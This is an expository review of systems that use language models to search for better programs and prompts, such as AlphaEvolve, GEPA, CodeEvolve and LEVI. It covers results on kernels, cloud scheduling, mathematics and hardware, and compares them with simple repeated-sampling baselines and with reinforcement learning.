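*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using AI to design computer systems, predicts that this kind of self-improvement will produce a "virtuous cycle" in which discovery keeps getting faster. Whether it does depends on what the evaluator measures. Getting better at a programming benchmark may well make an agent better at editing agents, because agents are programs, but getting better at coloured-grid tasks is much less likely to. Even on a programming benchmark, the cycle would slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

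### Faster code

Speed is convenient to optimise because a computer can measure it and the original program shows what the output should be. Agrawal and colleagues used a search to rewrite the prompt that instructs a model to write *kernels*, which are programs for graphics chips. The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of PyTorch operations used to test automatic kernel writing. The evaluator compiled each kernel, compared its output with PyTorch's and timed it.

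Of the 31 kernels, 27 were at least as fast as PyTorch's, 15 were at least 10% faster and eight were at least 20% faster. The best kernel for LayerNorm, an operation that rescales numbers between the layers of a neural network, ran 3.32 times as fast. It reads four numbers from memory at a time and adds up partial sums without going through slower shared memory. The team ran all the kernels on a V100, a chip from 2017, and a kernel that suits one chip's memory may do worse on another.

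Google has used AlphaEvolve on kernels that it runs at a very large scale. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This made an important kernel in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel widely used in language models, by up to 32.5%.

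The difference between speeding up part of a program and speeding up the whole program also matters for the Java results in *CodeEvolve* (Borra, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The system, built at the business software company Salesforce, first records which functions in a large codebase take the most time or run most often. It then searches for faster versions of those functions. A new version must compile and pass the tests before it can become a parent. The evaluator measures speed by replaying real production traffic in a sandbox.

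Borra and colleagues report an average speed-up of 15.22 times over seven functions. The individual results are very uneven:

| Function | One attempt by a model | CodeEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| `filterMap` | 42.31× | 90.34× |
| `getInstanceIdMutations` | 1.58× | 8.44× |
| `DomainSuffixPair.hashCode` | 1.32× | 2.06× |
| `ApiName` constructor | 0.85× | 1.85× |
| `ComposedApiName.equals` | 1.16× | 1.39× |
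| `FieldIdentifier.hashCode` | 1.38× | 1.27× |
| `serializeRowInfo` | 1.26× | 1.21× |

The median speed-up is 1.85 times, and the average falls to 2.7 without `filterMap`. The original `filterMap` searched an entire list again for every item it checked. CodeEvolve replaced the list with a hash set, which can be searched almost immediately. With lists of $n$ and $m$ items, this reduces the work from roughly $nm$ steps to $n+m$, so the speed-up depends mainly on how long the lists are. This is a standard fix, and a single attempt by a model often found a version of it.

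Some of the difference between CodeEvolve and single attempts may also come from the models used. The single attempts used Claude 4 Sonnet, while the CodeEvolve column averages runs with GPT-4.1, Llama 4, Mistral and an internal model. Still, CodeEvolve's largest relative advantage was on `getInstanceIdMutations`, where it found a new algorithm that avoids a slow text-matching loop, which single attempts rarely did. On the last two functions in the table, both methods found the same simple substitution, so the extra search gained nothing.

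Borra and colleagues also tested the system on Apex, Salesforce's programming language. The full version produced an average of 19.5 valid programs out of 20, compared with 7.9 for OpenEvolve, the open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve which the system is built on. Its best program scored only slightly higher than OpenEvolve's, at 0.9495 compared with 0.9415.

### Routing and scheduling

In the cloud routing problem, a company has to copy data from one place to several others, and cloud providers charge for data that leaves their networks. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the cheapest path to each destination separately. The program from *optimize_anything* builds a tree instead, so the data can cross an expensive link once and then branch out to several destinations.

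That explains much of the 40.2% saving, but it also shows that the baseline was weak. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already applied OpenEvolve to the same problem. The result matched the cost of the best published algorithm, which human researchers had designed for this purpose. A good part of the 40.2% was probably available without any search.

Cheng and colleagues argue that research on computer systems particularly suits this kind of optimisation, because a simulator can usually test a new scheduler or router cheaply and the code that needs to change is often short. They ran searches on 11 problems, and each search cost at most $20 and took at most 12 hours. A researcher also spent from a few hours to a few days setting up each problem.

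| Problem | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | Published method | 9% better repair score |
| Placing models on graphics chips | Published method | 18.5% cheaper |
| Running jobs on interruptible machines | Published method | Savings 7% higher on average |
| The same, across several regions | Adapted single-region method | 26% cheaper |
| Speeding up attention by skipping parts of it | Published method | 7% better on error and density |
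| Coordinating a team of agents | Published system | 7% better on programming tasks |
| Reordering tables for a language model | Published method | Similar reuse, 3 or 3.9 times faster |
| Spreading a model's experts over chips | A leading lab's internal program | Same balance, 2 or 5 times faster |
| Ordering database transactions in advance | Greedy method | 20% or 34% shorter |
| Copying data between clouds | Published method | Same cost |
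| Compressing a model's weights | Work in progress | Similar size, 14.2% worse predictions |

A row has two figures where the paper's summary and its detailed account disagree. The rows aren't strictly comparable because different students ran the searches in parallel with different settings.

Search can add to good human work, as it does in the problem of scheduling jobs on interruptible machines. Cloud companies rent out spare machines at discounts of 60% to 90% but can take them back at any time, and each interruption adds set-up time to the job. The published policy compares a job's progress with a steady schedule. When the job falls behind, the policy takes any spare machine available, even one likely to be taken back within minutes, so the job can spend much of its time restarting.

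The evolved policy keeps a record of how stable the cheap machines have been recently. If they look unreliable and the deadline is still far off, it waits. If time is running short, it pays for a regular machine. This version appeared in round 389 of 400, after earlier rounds had introduced the record, the safety margins and the categories of stability one at a time. It met every deadline in the tests. However, the team reported the final average over all the recorded cases, including the 30% used in the search.

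The problem of spreading experts concerns large language models that contain many sub-networks called *experts*, each of which handles some of the text. When demand shifts, the system has to redistribute the experts across chips so that no chip does too much of the work. An open-source program from the AI company DeepSeek took about 540 milliseconds to do this, and the leading lab's program took 19.6 milliseconds. The lab's program deals out the experts from busiest to least busy in a zigzag, from the first chip to the last and back again. OpenEvolve started from DeepSeek's program, independently arrived at the same zigzag and cut the time to 3.7 milliseconds, which supports the higher figure in the table. The proposer is unlikely to have seen the lab's program in training, since it isn't public, but people use the same zigzag in other settings, such as picking sports teams.

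The database problem is a less convincing success. In one version, the program must order transactions quickly and without full knowledge of what each will do. OpenEvolve began with a random ordering and arrived at the best published algorithm, probably because the proposer's training data included the paper describing it. When Cheng and colleagues dropped both restrictions, the search found schedules 34% shorter than that algorithm's, but the comparison is uneven because the published algorithm still worked within the restrictions.

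For reordering tables, the outcome owes a lot to the scoring formula. If consecutive rows begin with the same text, a language model can reuse its earlier work. Cheng and colleagues scored each program by

$$0.5\,h + 0.5\,\frac{1}{1+t}$$

where $h$ is the fraction of text that the model can reuse and $t$ is the program's running time. Cutting $t$ from 3 to 1 adds 0.125 to the score, which is as much as raising $h$ by 25 percentage points. It isn't surprising, then, that the search found a much faster program with about the same amount of reuse. Someone who cared mainly about the language model's bill would have wanted a different formula.

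Google's best-known scheduling result is a rule from AlphaEvolve for Borg, the software that assigns work to machines in the company's data centres. By May 2025 Borg had been using the rule for over a year, which is better evidence than any of the simulations above. Novikov and colleagues reported that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average. It is also simple enough for engineers to read and debug.

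### Mathematics

Agrawal and colleagues' packing of 26 circles came from a program of more than 480 lines that tries many starting arrangements. With GPT-5.1 as the proposer for both systems, *optimize_anything* reached a score of 2.63598 after 63 evaluations for $3.18, while OpenEvolve reached 2.6307 after 200 evaluations for $6.85.

Several systems have now produced packings that differ only in the later decimal places, so this problem may no longer be much use for judging which system is better. The version with 32 circles seems to be similar. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes a different system from Salesforce's, compares several proposers with AlphaEvolve's figure of 2.93794. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all beat it. With 50 extra rounds, the small open model gpt-oss-20B also beat it, reaching 2.93957, which is less than 0.1% higher.

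*optimize_anything* compares its system with Optuna, a standard tool for numerical optimisation, on 56 test problems. With 8,000 evaluations per problem, the system won 7, lost 9 and tied 40, according to an appendix. The paper's headline result of seven wins out of ten covers only selected problems on which Optuna struggled when it had few evaluations. Writing a special solver for each problem can help when a standard tool makes the wrong assumptions, but on most of the 56 problems it made no difference.

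AlphaEvolve has been applied to the widest range of mathematical problems. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open problems in geometry, number theory and other areas. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve set a new record in 11 dimensions with an arrangement of 593 spheres.

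A computer can verify directly that 593 spheres fit in such an arrangement, but this doesn't rule out fitting 594. Many of AlphaEvolve's results are similar, in that an example proves something is possible but leaves open whether a better one exists.

The same is true of AlphaEvolve's best-known algorithm, which multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications. According to Novikov and colleagues, this was the best known method for complex matrices before AlphaEvolve's.

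By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues had also reported solutions to some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, found with mathematicians including Terence Tao. They also reported better lower bounds for the travelling salesman problem and for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. Tao values the system mostly because it can quickly look for a counterexample to a proposed inequality or suggest what the extreme cases look like. Mathematicians can then look for a proof.

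### Hardware, science and business

Engineers describe chips in text, using languages such as Verilog, so the same search can improve a circuit. In 2025 AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices. Google checked that the circuit still did the same job and added the change to an upcoming version of its AI chip, the TPU. A year later, Google was using AlphaEvolve routinely in TPU design. By then AlphaEvolve had also found better policies for caches and reduced extra writing to disk by 20% in Spanner, one of Google's main databases.

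The scientific results from 2026 are more varied. AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30%. It also improved a neural network that looks for workable ways to distribute power across electricity grids, and the share of cases in which the network found one rose from 14% to over 88%. Pushmeet Kohli, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, notes that the benefit to grids has so far appeared in simulations. AlphaEvolve also suggested quantum circuits for Google's Willow processor with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones, and researchers used the suggested circuits to simulate molecules.

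Companies outside Google report gains too. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic found routes 10.4% more efficient than its earlier ones and expects to cut travel by over 15,000 kilometres a year. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, made the training and use of one type of model about four times faster. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that AlphaEvolve had since become generally available on Google's platform for businesses.

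These figures come from Google's own announcement, which lists only successes, so it is unclear how many projects AlphaEvolve failed to improve. The announcement also describes most of the baselines in only a few words. The results that Google built into its chips or runs in its data centres are more credible than the customer stories, because Google had to test them before relying on them.

In the latest work, from November 2026, Google researchers used teams of agents instead of a single proposer. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how the agents improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. A Japanese news report, らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), quotes the main figures. The agents cut the computing resources needed for a nuclear fusion simulation,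 a measure combining the number of qubits and operations, by a factor of 11.8. They also made a routine for calculating arcsines, which many quantum algorithms use, 290 times faster.

These are savings in the resources that the algorithms would need on a large, error-corrected quantum computer. The agents' solutions come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Proof checking is a much stronger evaluator than a set of tests, because it requires a circuit to be correct on all inputs, including unusual ones that the tests might miss.

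### Drawings

The drawings are the targets furthest from ordinary programming. The artefact is code that produces an image, and the vision model rates 12 or 13 aspects of the image separately, so a drawing with an excellent bicycle and a poor pelican can still become a parent. Agrawal and colleagues also produced a 3D model of a unicorn without supplying any starting code. They described the goal, and the proposer wrote the first version.

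The pelican's score more than doubled, but the search was maximising that score. The five human evaluators' preference is better evidence that the drawings improved, but they compared the drawings only with a model's first attempts. Picking the best of 50 drawings would also have beaten most first attempts.

### What the successful targets share

All of these targets are text, or something that text can produce or describe. For example, a program can generate the list of numbers that defines a circle packing, and Verilog can describe a chip.

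Their evaluators also give partial credit. A packing with slightly larger circles gets a slightly higher score, and a scheduling policy that saves 3% beats one that saves 2%. This lets the search build a solution from small improvements, as it did with the policy for interruptible machines. If the score were pass or fail on a single hard problem, nearly all early candidates would fail and the search could not choose between them. Partial credit isn't always a reliable guide, though. When the zigzag first appeared in the search for a way to spread experts, it sometimes made the balance worse. The large gain came only after OpenEvolve used it at several stages of the program.

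The remaining common feature is cheap, repeatable scoring. Most of Cheng and colleagues' simulators were cheap enough to run that a hundred or more rounds cost a few dollars. A circle packing gets the same score every time, while a coding agent's score can change from one run to the next, so judging the agent properly takes more runs. Writing a good evaluator can still take a lot of effort because, as InfoQ notes, it has to capture every property the team cares about.

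A target can have all these features and still not improve. Compressing a model's weights was a programming task with a numerical score, but after 200 rounds of search over 12 hours, the result was worse than the researchers' own version. Researchers publish few failures like this, so it's difficult to estimate how often targets that look suitable fail to improve.

Some problems are slow or expensive to score because each test needs a long simulation or a physical experiment. A faster, less expensive stand-in can predict the test's result, but its predictions become unreliable because the search soon moves towards candidates unlike the ones used to build it. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by evolving the stand-in along with the target program. A language model writes small prediction programs, and the system corrects them as real results come in. Janus uses the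 predictions only to decide which candidates to test first, and no candidate joins the pool until it has passed the real test. The evolved predictors ranked promising candidates more accurately than the original ones did.

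## Where do the gains come from, and do simpler methods match them?

Most of the results so far compare a finished system with its starting point. They show that the whole loop can improve a text, but the improvement could come from the feedback the proposer reads, the proposer's own ability, the search design or just the number of attempts.

It's easy to underestimate what attempts alone can do. If a model has probability $p$ of writing a good enough program in one try, then $N$ independent tries produce at least one with probability

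$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each independent try has a $p = 1\%$ chance of success, at least one of 300 tries succeeds 95% of the time, without any feedback or selection of earlier attempts to build on. With $p = 0.01\%$, this happens only 3% of the time. An elaborate search should therefore help most when the model is very unlikely to reach the solution in one step and earlier attempts make later ones better.

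### Feedback

In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal and colleagues ran searches with and without side information. In circle packing, the full version reached the best result, and the search that received only a score stopped at 93.96% of it. When each kernel had its own search, the share of kernels that ran at least 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch's was 32.3% with side information and 12.9% without it, which would fit 10 and 4 kernels out of 31.

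The average speed-up also fell, from 4.11 to 1.15 times, but the count of kernels is the better measure. If the 4.11 average covers the same 31 kernels, the ten fast ones must average more than 10 times PyTorch's speed, so a few extreme results account for most of that average.

The team also optimised a prompt for the Facility Support Analysis dataset, where the side information was only a set of sub-scores for different aspects of the answer. The search reached a validation score of 0.80 after about 100 rollouts with the sub-scores, compared with about 600 when it had only the overall score. The final test scores were closer, at 86.32 with the sub-scores and 82.5 without, so in this case the main benefit was needing fewer rollouts.

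In the circle-packing runs, the proposer used the extra information to change its method. When the radii collapsed, it switched to linear programming, a standard way to find the best values under constraints. When the centres were poorly placed, it switched to a method that adjusts the centres as well as the radii.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, *optimize_anything* can also use sub-scores to decide which candidates stay on the Pareto frontier, so removing the sub-scores may have weakened the selection of parents as well as the feedback. Second, some of the side information contained expert knowledge. For kernels, the evaluator returned compiler errors and relevant passages from Nvidia's chip documentation. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their gains come from side information that experts designed.

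An experiment in the GEPA paper suggests how much such documentation can help. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write kernels for an AMD chip, with up to ten rounds of corrections for each. The kernels used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. Letting the model consult technical manuals raised this to 16.33%, without any prompt optimisation. A single prompt from GEPA raised it to 26.85% with no manuals available at run time. However, GEPA's feedback had quoted the manuals during the search, so the prompt already contained some of their content, and 16.33% is a fairer baseline for GEPA than 4.25%.

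When the feedback consists of past answers, the proposer may see only some of them, so the optimiser needs a way to choose which. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine strategies for choosing them on five datasets, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B as both executor and proposer. In each of 20 rounds, the executor answered 20 training questions with the current prompt, and the proposer wrote five new versions of the prompt. In most strategies, the proposer saw three answers for each version it wrote, and the version was tested on three questions before being considered further. The last column below leaves out LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems with unusually large gains.

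| What the proposer read | Average test accuracy | Gain in points | Gain without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 53.9% | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Balanced mix of failures and successes | 53.4% | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Examples on every second attempt | 51.1% | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| No examples, but new versions tested on three questions | 50.4% | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Random mix | 49.6% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| No examples and no such test | 47.3% | 1.4 | 0.0 |

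Showing only failures scored highest, but nearly all of its lead comes from one dataset, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. The scoring on that dataset counted answers that hit the length limit as failures, so some of the gain could come from prompts that kept answers short.

More surprisingly, a proposer that saw no examples did about as well as one that read a random mix of them, provided that the search tested its rewrites. In these experiments, testing the new prompts seems to have mattered about as much as reading the old mistakes. But the differences are small compared with the noise. Several searches on one dataset returned the starting prompt unchanged, and its measured accuracy still varied from 36.2% to 37.6%. Zhou and Cheng also ran each search only once, and they gave every strategy the same number of rounds rather than the same amount of computation.

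These findings can be consistent with those from *optimize_anything*. A compiler error contains facts that a proposer can't easily guess, such as the line where a program failed. Three wrong answers to science questions may be little help in phrasing a general instruction, and a 9-billion-parameter model may be bad at diagnosing its own mistakes.

### The proposer

A stronger proposer usually helps, and *optimize_anything* reports how much more it costs. On circle packing, GPT-5.1 raised the score from 0.98 to 2.636 for $6.00, while the much cheaper GPT-5-nano reached 2.512 for $0.50. On the AIME competition, GPT-5.1's search cost $6.44 and produced a prompt that scored 60.0%. GPT-5-nano's prompt scored 50.0%, solving only one more of the 30 problems than the original prompt. Its search still cost $3.71 because most of the money went on running the executor.

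But being good at a task isn't quite the same skill as improving other attempts at it. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same search with 15 models on eight tasks. These were two versions each of planning routes, writing prompts, finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing items into bins. Every search ran for 30 generations from a fixed starting population, and the study produced about 72,000 candidates for roughly $500.

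The team measured each model's one-shot ability by its best result from 12 separate attempts without any search. Models that did well on this measure tended to finish the search with better results, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4o had the highest one-shot average, 53.3 on a scale normalised within each task, and finished at 77.4. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model started at 42.8 and finished first, at 81.6. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first generation with 56.9 but finished at 75.3.

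The best optimisers were what Zhang and colleagues call *local refiners*, which made small changes and often improved on the parent candidate. Weaker optimisers jumped between very different ideas, occasionally making a large gain and then stalling for a long time. The novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final score. Within a generation, novelty made a new record more likely only if the candidates as a group stayed fairly close together.

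How often a search set a new record explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as one-shot ability did, but this is partly circular because a search with more records will tend to end higher. A more useful measure is the share of a model's candidates that beat their own parents. Adding this share to a statistical model that already included one-shot ability and edit size raised the explained variation from 20% to 37%. However, measuring it requires running at least part of a search.

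The team then replaced some of a strong refiner's candidates with those of a weaker refiner that had similar one-shot ability. Results on route planning and bin packing got steadily worse as the weaker model's share grew, while the effect on prompts was smaller and less consistent. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate refinement as the cause.

The search also chose parents only from the top fifth of the population, which may suit models that make small improvements. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are old, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a proposer now. It still makes sense to compare a few models in short trial searches before paying for the most expensive one.

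### Search design

Tanveer (2026) argues in *LEVI* that many systems pay for large models to make up for a poor search. LEVI first generates several deliberately different solutions and keeps even the weak ones. Like AlphaEvolve, it then sorts programs into bins. LEVI's bins are based on features such as the number of loops or the scores on different cases. A small model makes about 90% of the edits. Occasionally, a larger model reads good programs from widely separated bins and tries to write one that belongs with none of them.

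Tanveer tested LEVI on seven of the systems problems that Cheng and colleagues had used, and compared it with the best published results from five other systems. LEVI beat them all on six of the seven. For copying data between clouds, for example, it found routes costing 578.10, against a previous best of 623.69. It spent $4.50 on each of five of these problems, while the earlier searches had budgets of $15 to $30.

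The sixth win, on ordering database transactions, cost $12.50 compared with $20, a much smaller saving than the 3.3 to 6.7 times reported in the paper. Some of the wins are also narrow, such as 51.7 against 51.4 for scheduling jobs on interruptible machines in one region.

Those comparisons mix different models, prompts and budgets. In a better-controlled test on two of the problems, Tanveer gave LEVI, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA the same small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 750 evaluations each, and ran every system three times. On the transaction-ordering problem, LEVI averaged 67.6, OpenEvolve 59.9 and GEPA 54.4. On the interruptible-machines problem, LEVI was near its peak score after about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve took over 600 to get close to that level. This is good evidence that the design of a search can matter when the model is fixed.

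Much of LEVI's advantage came from its varied starting solutions. Without them, its score on transaction ordering fell from 68.3 to 62.8, and on the interruptible machines task it barely improved on the original program. Varied starting solutions are also one of the simplest parts of the design, and anyone could add them to another system by asking for several different approaches before refining any of them.

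A better search didn't always remove the need for a larger model. With a budget of $0.50 per problem, LEVI did slightly better on transaction ordering without the large model (67.4) than with it (64.7). But on spreading a model's experts across chips, the version without the large model kept producing near-identical programs and stalled at 57.2, while the full system reached 63.9. The large model was worth its price when the search needed a different kind of algorithm, but not when small edits were enough.

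This also helps reconcile LEVI with the trajectory study, which found no general benefit from novelty. LEVI keeps a varied collection of programs, but most of its edits are small refinements of a single parent, so a search can preserve variety without every edit being novel.

For prompts, LEVI saves rollouts by scoring candidates on only 30 or 40 validation examples during most of the search. It first runs five trial prompts on all the examples, then picks a subset that ranks those prompts in nearly the same order. Across four benchmarks, LEVI averaged 62.02 with 2,191 rollouts, and GEPA averaged 61.28 with 4,985. According to the abstract, LEVI matched or exceeded GEPA on all four, but it scored lower on two, by 3.3 and 2.1 points. Its higher average depends on one instruction-following benchmark, where it led by 7.7 points. GEPA's figures are identical to those in its own paper, so Tanveer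 probably did not rerun GEPA.

*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) goes further and removes full validation from the search. The system picks parents at random and accepts any new prompt that beats its parent on a few training questions. Once it has 100 prompts, it validates 20 of them and returns the best. GEPA ran 30 full validations in the comparison.

Choosing prompts at random for validation worked about as well as training a small neural network to choose them. This is plausible because the random method always validates the starting prompt and 19 others, which gives it about an 89% chance of including at least one of the ten best new prompts. Across two models and five datasets, one of the system's two versions came first in seven of the ten combinations. Having two versions gave the system two chances to win each time, so the result supports the cheaper design but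 doesn't establish that it is better than GEPA.

Much of the benefit of GEPA's frontier rule for choosing parents may come from spreading attempts over many parents, and less from the particular rule. The frontier rule gained about twice as much as always picking the best candidate, and beam search, which kept the top four, did slightly worse than always picking the best. But both alternatives concentrate on the top candidates, and choosing parents at random would also avoid that concentration.

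### Related problems in one search

Another design choice is whether to share one search between problems. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly chosen kernels with an equivalent budget per kernel. Separate searches matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 50% of the kernels, and a shared search did so on 90%. When the threshold was 1.1 times PyTorch's speed, the figures were 25% and 40%. At 1.2 times, both were 15%.

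Sharing tricks between kernels got more of them up to a respectable speed but didn't produce more of the fastest ones. The paper's main text describes the advantage of sharing as growing at higher speeds, but its detailed tables show the advantage disappearing. The tables also include a test on the ten kernels that had done best in the shared search. That choice favours sharing, because some of those kernels will have done well by luck, but the two methods still tied at 1.2 times.

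In circle packing, however, sharing the search among different numbers of circles lowered the score, because a solution for one number helps little with another. The score fell from 2.6360 to 2.6313 with seven numbers sharing the search, and to 2.5973 with eleven.

### Reinforcement learning

GEPA's best-known result is that it outscored GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by about 6 points on average. The results on individual benchmarks, all with Qwen3 8B, make that average easier to interpret.

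| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
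| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |

Most of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from the two document-search tasks. On the other four, its average lead is only 0.7 points, and on AIME it is 6 points behind. The instruction to use the second search to look for what the first one missed fits in one sentence of a prompt, whereas GRPO has to learn this from many rewarded and unrewarded attempts. Mathematical skill is harder to put into an instruction, so it makes sense that GEPA's advantage was small or negative on the maths tasks.

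GRPO was given more rollouts than GEPA, but 24,000 is modest for reinforcement learning, and Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used hundreds of thousands. Their result shows that GEPA learns faster from a few thousand attempts, but it doesn't show that GEPA would still be ahead after a long training run.

GEPA also benefited from written feedback designed for each task. The main GRPO runs used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, although training all the weights gave a similar result. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, GEPA fell short of reinforcement learning in two of three environments with exploitable scoring.

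Rollout counts also leave out other resources the methods need. GRPO needs hardware that can train the model, while GEPA needs extra calls to a proposer. Prompts can also be reused with another model. Those that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, whereas Qwen's trained weights can't be used in GPT-4.1 Mini.

The two methods can also work together. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA during GRPO training and counts the rollouts of both. GEPA may use at most 10,000 rollouts in each pass through the training data, equal to two more per problem, so the fair comparison is between the combined system with six training rollouts per problem and GRPO alone with eight. The study also directly tests whether the prompt search needs to be so elaborate, by replacing GEPA with a single round of self-criticism on each hard problem.

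### Repeated sampling and other simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) is the most direct challenge to elaborate search. It tests two very simple methods. *Independent sampling* asks a model for a program many times, without showing it earlier attempts, and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* asks for a batch of programs, shows the model some of those that ran without errors, chosen at random regardless of score, and asks for another batch.

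They gave these methods and ShinkaEvolve $20 each on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert advice. The arrows show whether higher or lower is better.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve, budget unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
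| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn problem for triangles ↑ | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
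| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles ↑ | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling beat it on two, tied on two and lost on five. Both simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can generate many programs at the same time.

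The comparison has weaknesses. Running all three methods cost over $70 per problem, so the team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run on each, and a single run can be lucky or unlucky. ShinkaEvolve also split its budget between Gemini 2.5 Pro and two cheaper models, while the simple methods used only Pro. But the team wasn't hostile to ShinkaEvolve. Lange, its lead developer, helped with its runs, and Risi works at Sakana AI, where Gideoni did part of the work as an intern.

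Gideoni and colleagues also found that the setup around a search, such as the prompt, can matter more than the search itself. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes the best known score, a hint to put larger circles near the centre and the name of a suitable numerical solver. The system reached its published result in three out of three runs with these hints, but in only one out of three without them. Three runs is very few, but the result is a good reason to distrust comparisons between systems that used different prompts.

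They then rewrote the uncertainty inequality problem, on which every method had reached 0.3521, so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. All three methods improved to 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The earlier searches had improved the best published figure only from 0.3523 to 0.3521, so the human change to the problem produced a gain almost 20 times as large.

The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. On ten optimisation problems from a programming-contest benchmark, with 50 programs per method, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialised system, on six. When the task was to design an agent for AIME problems, the search methods did worse than a design that needs no search and takes the model's most common answer after asking the same question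 five or ten times. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that one run of the earlier system ADAS on this kind of task cost about $300.

Their budgets were small, so elaborate search might outperform simpler methods with more money. As evidence against this, they cite a May 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open mathematical statements. Those experiments cost hundreds of dollars each.

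Some of the results suggest that search does more than sample repeatedly. Independent sampling beat AIDE in only two of the ten competitions, far fewer than the sequential version did, so seeing earlier programs clearly helped there. On the kissing number problem, both simple methods stopped at 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve reached 593. Most good answers to that problem extend a known arrangement, which a model seldom does on its first try. However, AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its search design may not explain the difference.

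The best evidence on the other side is LEVI's controlled comparison, which found large differences between search designs with the same model and number of evaluations. Tanveer didn't include independent or sequential sampling, so LEVI might beat ShinkaEvolve without beating the simple methods by much. The models may also explain part of the disagreement. LEVI's test used a small open model that tends to repeat the same few ideas, and a search that forces variety should help such a model most. Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger, and its independent attempts may already have been varied and good enough to make a more complex search unnecessary.

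## Why can the score rise when nothing has improved?

Elaborate search and repeated sampling both produce many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. This selection raises the score even if all the candidates are equally good.

Write a candidate's measured score $M$ as its true quality $Q$ plus an error $\varepsilon$:

$$M = Q + \varepsilon$$

The error in a candidate's score comes from the particular tasks in the test and from chance in the executor's answers. It may average zero for any one candidate. But a candidate can get the top score through high quality, a lucky error or both, so the winner's score overstates its quality on average.

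Builders who bid for a contract have the same problem. Each estimates the cost and the lowest bid wins, so the winner has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money. This is called the *winner's curse*. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University described the equivalent for anyone who picks the option with the best estimate, and named it the *optimiser's curse*. Picking that option can be sensible, but the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out that it is a mistake to take its estimate at face value.

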